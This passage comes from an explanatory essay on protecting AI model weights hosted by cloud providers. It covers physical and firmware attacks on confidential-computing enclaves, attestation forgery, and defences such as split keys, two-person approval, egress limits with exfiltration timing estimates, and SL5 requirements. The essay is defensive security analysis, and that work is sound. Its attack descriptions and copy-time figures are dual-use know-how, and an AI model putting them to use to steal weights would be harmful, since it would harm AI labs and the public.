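While signing, the processor looks up entries in a table, and *k* determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries and worked out *k* piece by piece by watching which ones the processor fetched during a single signature. Rearranging the equation then gives the key, *d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*.

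With the stolen Intel key, the attackers could sign false attestations on any computer. They ran AI software with no protection while it passed the checks for both Intel's and Nvidia's confidential computing. For the Nvidia check, they presented a genuine attestation from an accelerator in a different computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel's verification also gave its highest level of trust to an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

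The researchers did not steal any model weights, but a lab's key service could accept the same kind of forgery and send the decryption key to a thief. The size of the weights would offer little protection against a thief at the provider, because that thief already has the encrypted file and could decrypt all of it at full speed.

If the lab's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief can use a key from a processor in a private workshop instead of tapping one of the lab's own servers. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest that customers list the individual processors they trust, or verify that a machine is in a secure data centre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that standard attestation of an Nvidia accelerator does not show where the accelerator is, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to fill this kind of gap.

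### When the provider owns the building

Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover attacks of this kind. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no countermeasures. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept the position it had taken on the first two attacks, for which it did not plan to issue a CVE number. Intel told the researchers that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

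Intel offers an integrity check on its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory requests, but it doesn't stop a passive board from reading encrypted data. Intel also advised customers to understand how well a machine's owner physically protects it.

This advice is reasonable for someone who trusts the provider and fears an outside intruder. The provider's guards can keep intruders away from the servers, and none of the intruders at Microsoft, Okta or Railway needed to enter a building. Confidential computing can still exclude engineers who work remotely, like those in China who maintained Microsoft's government cloud, because they can't fit a board to a server.

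The advice doesn't help a lab that fears the provider itself. The provider's managers control the guards and cameras and can send a team to a server, as Anthropic's critics imagined. The provider also controls the host's operating system, which Chuang and colleagues had to modify to route the data they wanted through the module they were tapping. An outside thief would have to break into both the building and the host.

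A list of trusted processors would not help against a team working for the provider, because the team could tap a machine on the list. Proof that the machine is in the provider's data centre would only confirm that the provider has access to it. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, named maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server and said the attack leaves no trace.

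The makers have sometimes claimed more in their advertising than in their replies. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) cites Nvidia's claim to protect data even from people with physical access. Researchers often exclude physical attacks, as Intel and AMD do. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about AI models, excludes attacks that use memory boards or swap accelerators.

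The two highest security levels in RAND's report on securing model weights require the enclave to include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their current processors don't fully provide this, so a lab can't reach those levels with these processors just by turning on confidential computing.

The 2026 attack on AMD's Milan processors doesn't fall under the exclusion, because it needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains how the researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and read a secret stored in its fuses, from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with this secret could presumably claim, falsely, that a machine is running the latest, repaired firmware. Milan is an older generation, and a lab can refuse to release its keys to Milan machines.

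### Who must still be trusted

Confidential computing removes many of the provider's employees from the list of people who could read the weights, but the lab still depends on several groups:

- The chip makers must design the hardware and firmware correctly. In February 2025, for example, Google disclosed a weakness that let someone with control of a server load altered low-level instructions into AMD processors.
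- The people who guard the makers' root signing keys must keep them secret. Someone who stole a root key could certify false chips.
- Factories and carriers must deliver the machines without altering them.
- The authors of the loader, and of every library and driver it uses, must not leak the weights by accident or on purpose. The same applies to anyone who compiles the code.
- Whoever controls the key service must approve only safe programs and remove old ones from the list.
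- Anyone who can open a running server must leave it alone, at least until processors can resist such attacks.

Spreading work across several clouds does little to reduce the first two risks, since many providers buy the same processors. The damage from a key like the one taken in TEE.fail is easier to limit, because the key belongs to a single processor and Intel can revoke it once somebody discovers the theft. The theft of a processor maker's root key would affect every lab and provider that relied on that maker.

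The separation of roles that Schneier describes also disappears when the provider makes the chip. Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic uses and runs the data centres that house them. To rely on an attestation signed by Google, Anthropic would therefore have to trust the company that the enclave was supposed to exclude.

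## Defences a lab can run itself

A lab that cannot shut its provider out of a running machine can still reduce what a thief gains from a failure at the provider. It decides where it keeps its encryption keys, how its staff log in, how fast data can leave its machines and how many companies hold its weights.

### Keys held outside the cloud

The lab can encrypt a checkpoint before uploading it and keep the key in a hardware security module on its own premises. The provider then stores a file it can't read. This protects the checkpoint in storage even if an attacker forges login tokens or copies disks.

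Some providers offer a more convenient arrangement called external key management. The provider's storage service still encrypts and decrypts the files, but it needs a key service that the lab runs elsewhere to unlock each file's key. The lab can refuse any request, and it gets its own record of every one. Once the lab approves a request, though, the provider's software handles the file's key and the readable weights. The lab may also approve a request made with a forged token if it relies on the provider to identify the requester.

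Neither arrangement protects weights while they are in use. The lab also has to keep the key safe, because losing the only copy would make the checkpoint useless. Storing a second copy of the key in another city guards against a fire but gives a thief another place to steal it from.

### Logins bound to a device

A hardware login key protects only the login, and at BeyondTrust an intruder got around one with a stolen session cookie. A device-bound session makes a stolen cookie much less useful. At login, a security chip in the laptop creates a pair of keys, and the service records the public one and issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. To renew the cookie, the browser must have the chip sign a fresh random number with the private key, which never leaves the chip. A thief who copied the cookie from a support file would have to use it within those few minutes. Malicious software on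 the laptop could still use the chip while an engineer was logged in.

Both measures protect staff laptops and the sessions that start there, but the lab still has to trust the identity provider. A bound token normally identifies the device's public key, so someone who stole the provider's signing key could forge a token that identifies their own device's key, and it would pass the check. The provider's support staff may also be able to register a new login key for an engineer, so the lab should treat every new registration as a possible attack until that engineer confirms it in person.

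### A second check before the weights open

A lab can run its own approval service for access to the weights, with login keys that approvers register directly with the service. Approvers sign each request individually, and each request names the file, the machine and the time limit. A false login from the identity provider is then not enough to open a checkpoint.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights (*Activating ASL3 Protections*). A calculation by Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's report on securing weights, supports this rule (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). If 50 employees can each read the weights, and the lab is 98 per cent sure of each one, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or a little over a third. That leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak.

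If a theft takes two dishonest employees, and each of the 50 with access has a 2 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two are dishonest is 1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49, or about 26 per cent. With five employees, it is about 0.4 per cent. These figures assume that the employees act independently, but they suggest that a lab gains most by combining the two-person rule with a short list of people with access.

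As with OpenAI's AccessManager, a control-plane administrator might still bypass the approvers. The lab can prevent this by making the approvals necessary for decryption. It could split the decryption key *k* into a random number *a* and a second number *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where each bit of *b* is 1 if the corresponding bits of *k* and *a* differ and 0 if they match. One approver's device holds *a* and another's holds *b*. Neither number alone reveals anything about *k*, but *a* ⊕ *b* restores it. A provider administrator who changed the access rule would get only the encrypted file.

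### Alerts, replacements and clean files

The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion with its own alert on Microsoft's logs. A lab can do something similar by comparing the provider's record of file access with its own records of approvals and key requests. If someone reads a checkpoint without approval, the records won't match. The lab can also plant a false checkpoint or a credential that no real program uses, and treat any attempt to use it as suspicious. It should copy the logs out of the provider's tenant before an intruder with administrator rights can delete them.

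These alerts cover only the identity and control-plane activity that the provider records and passes on, and they may come too late. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not work at the data speeds AI requires, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. A lab can make those decisions easier by setting up in advance a way to block access to stored weights without stopping a training run.

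After a supplier's breach, the lab has to replace every credential the supplier held. To do this, it needs a list showing who issued each one, what it gives access to and which programs use it. Cloudflare left four credentials unreplaced because it believed they were unused, so a safer rule is to cancel any credential that nobody can explain.

Responding quickly helps only after the lab hears about the breach. If a supplier takes nine days to warn the lab, as Fireworks may have done with Notion, and the lab then takes an hour to disable the stolen key, the key works for nine days and an hour. Replacing keys automatically every day would reduce this to a day at most, unless the thief still has access to the supplier's systems and can take the new key too. However, programs usually get such short-lived keys from an identity provider, so the lab becomes more dependent on that provider.

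The list also has to include suppliers' staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. The essay does not report that the group stole the model's weights.

Removing cookies and tokens from support files protects the lab's sessions from an intruder in the support system. An administrator can also log out after making a recording, which should cancel the session it contains. Recording the fault in a test tenant, from an account with few rights, is safer still. Memory snapshots need the same care, since one from a machine running a model could contain part of the weights. The lab still has to trust the support staff's own tools, which may give them access to its tenant without any file.

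### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Copying a model with *N* parameters stored at *b* bytes each takes *t* = 8*Nb*/*r* seconds at *r* bits per second. The table shows this time for a model of one trillion parameters. The last column shows the time if the thief first compresses the weights to half a byte per parameter, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

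| Outgoing speed | 2 terabytes (two bytes per parameter) | 0.5 terabytes (half a byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A site that serves text could support many users under a limit of 100 megabits per second, which is enough for about two million words every second at six bytes per word. Images and video would need more capacity. A careful thief would leave most of the connection to real users, and taking only a tenth of it would mean needing more than 18 days to copy the full two terabytes, which gives the lab more time to notice.

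In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as "preliminary". Its systems could block traffic when unusually heavy network use suggested theft. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would still find it very difficult to finish copying before being caught. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data left its internal systems.

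The limits work only if the thief cannot change them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that Anthropic enforced its limits in the network, whereas RAND's fourth security level, SL4, requires hardware to enforce them. On a rented network, the limit may be a setting in the provider's control plane. An intruder there could raise it, or bypass it through the provider's management network. The lab could install its own limiting device between the machines and the outside connection, but a provider technician could still run a cable around it or carry out two terabytes on a pocket-sized drive.

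*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a hardware limit on the speed of outgoing data. It is a first draft from the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads. The machines that hold the weights would sit in a separate area whose outgoing connection physically could not exceed a set speed. To stay under that limit, the lab could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combine results before sending them out. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the speed, and they warn that the method fails unless the weights are much larger than the data that must leave.

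For that reason, it does not protect research ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the methods behind a model can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Thiergart noted that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. An intruder at a provider could send that within a second over even the slowest connection in the table.

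### One provider or several

A lab that uses several providers can keep working if one of them fails or ends its contract. It can also push harder for better security, because it can take its business elsewhere. But each provider that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from. If four providers each had an independent 3 per cent chance of such a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11 per cent.

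The chances may not be independent. If staff log in to all four clouds through one identity provider, a single breach there could expose every copy. The intruder could then take a different part of the model from each site. With ten sites, each limited to 100 megabits per second, copying the full two terabytes would take about four and a half hours, compared with 44 hours from one site. A lab therefore has to monitor the total traffic across all its sites as well as the traffic at each one.

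A second provider improves secrecy when a thief has to break into both. The lab could keep the encrypted weights with one provider and the key service with another, so that neither could decrypt a stored checkpoint alone. The SL5 draft applies the same principle to connections between buildings. It requires traffic to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that if one device had a flaw, the other would still protect the data.

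A lab can also limit which providers receive each model. Released models have to run where customers need them, but an unreleased model can stay at one or two sites. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that labs should first strengthen protection for internal models that are riskier than any they have released, such as versions without safety training. Few people need access to those models, so limiting where they run would cause relatively little disruption.

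### Owning the data centre

A lab with its own buildings, machines and management software would no longer have to trust a provider's technicians, engineers and support desk, but it would still have to trust its construction companies, chip makers and software suppliers. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of SolarWinds. In an attack that began in 2019, intruders added a backdoor to the company's software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the altered updates, and the intruders used the backdoor against more than 200 of them, including Microsoft. They had access for an estimated 14 months. A lab that installed such an update in its own data centre would be as exposed as one that rented from a provider.

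The lab would also have to do the provider's security work at least as well as the provider does. It would need guards, staff who can fix the hypervisor and firmware at any hour, and a login service with well-protected signing keys. Large cloud companies have had many years to build these teams, and Linwei Ding was still able to copy Google's documents for almost a year.

Anthropic is taking on more of this work. In October 2026, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. It said both areas matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal machines. Anthropic will only partly own these centres, because it will rent the new American buildings.

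For security, control of a building matters more than legal ownership. A lab can exclude most of the people it would worry about at a cloud provider by renting an empty building, hiring the guards, installing the servers and running the remote controllers itself. Owning the building does not give the lab this protection if a contractor runs it.

### What the highest security levels require

On RAND's scale, SL4 and SL5 concern attacks by states. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and SL5 covers most of their top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion, backed by a state's existing infrastructure.

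The draft does not forbid rented sites, but every building that connects to the protected network must meet all the requirements. The last column of the table gives inferences about what some of these requirements would mean for a lab's provider.

| Layer | What the SL5 draft requires | Consequence for a rented site |
|---|---|---|
| Building and staff | Two people with the highest clearance present; an escort for anyone without it, including vendors | The provider's technicians could not work there alone |
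| Network and control plane | No connection to outside networks | The provider could not manage the machines remotely, and logins would need a service inside the protected network |
| AI chips | Memory that the host computer cannot read, whatever software it runs | Control of the hypervisor would not be enough to read the weights |
| Copies of the weights | Each protected area in one building, with large transfers only on encrypted drives | The lab could not copy a checkpoint to another site over the network |
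| Subcontractors | The same controls as in the main contract | The provider's own suppliers would have to meet the lab's rules |

An ordinary cloud service could not meet the second requirement, because its provider manages it from outside. Under SL5, the provider's role would therefore be closer to renting out a facility than to running a service.

Some of these defences may be impossible for now. The draft says that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor's enclave, and that chip makers need years to add new security features. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The ban on large network transfers could prevent labs from training one model across several sites, a problem that Thiergart and colleagues list as major and unsolved.

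Serving a finished model is easier to isolate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run trained models, and says that proven technology is enough to build them today. They would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, a much narrower use than a lab's daily research. Still, the proposal offers an answer to Thiergart, who asked in 2025 whether a lab could serve a model at SL5 at all.

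### How far the labs are from SL5

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that it postponed part of its work on isolated networks to focus on more immediate security improvements. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had not focused on corresponding physical protection. Anthropic now plans to serve models from isolated environments "in the near future" and aims to complete a strong majority of its other main security improvements by July 2027.

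This is real progress, but the prototypes leave out the guards, shielding and access rules that SL5 requires, which matter most against a provider that controls the building. The public roadmap doesn't place Anthropic on RAND's scale, and the company withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading labs at roughly SL3, with some measures from SL4, which is slightly higher than Thiergart's informal estimate a year earlier. It found less public detail about OpenAI than about Anthropic. Both estimates are outsiders' judgements, and no published audit supports either.

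Anthropic's current policy also separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. SL4 appears in the industry recommendations, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Other work is moving towards common rules that a lab could write into its contracts. The agenda of a July 2026 NIST workshop lists a RAND standard for SL3, a government framework for AI data centres and the SL5 draft (NIST, 2026). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the top level.

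The SL5 task force wants labs to be capable, by 2028 or 2029, of reaching SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. Anthropic's six-year contract with Volta, signed in 2026, runs well past 2029, so the plans for any site it covers would already need to include suitable walls, doors and chips.
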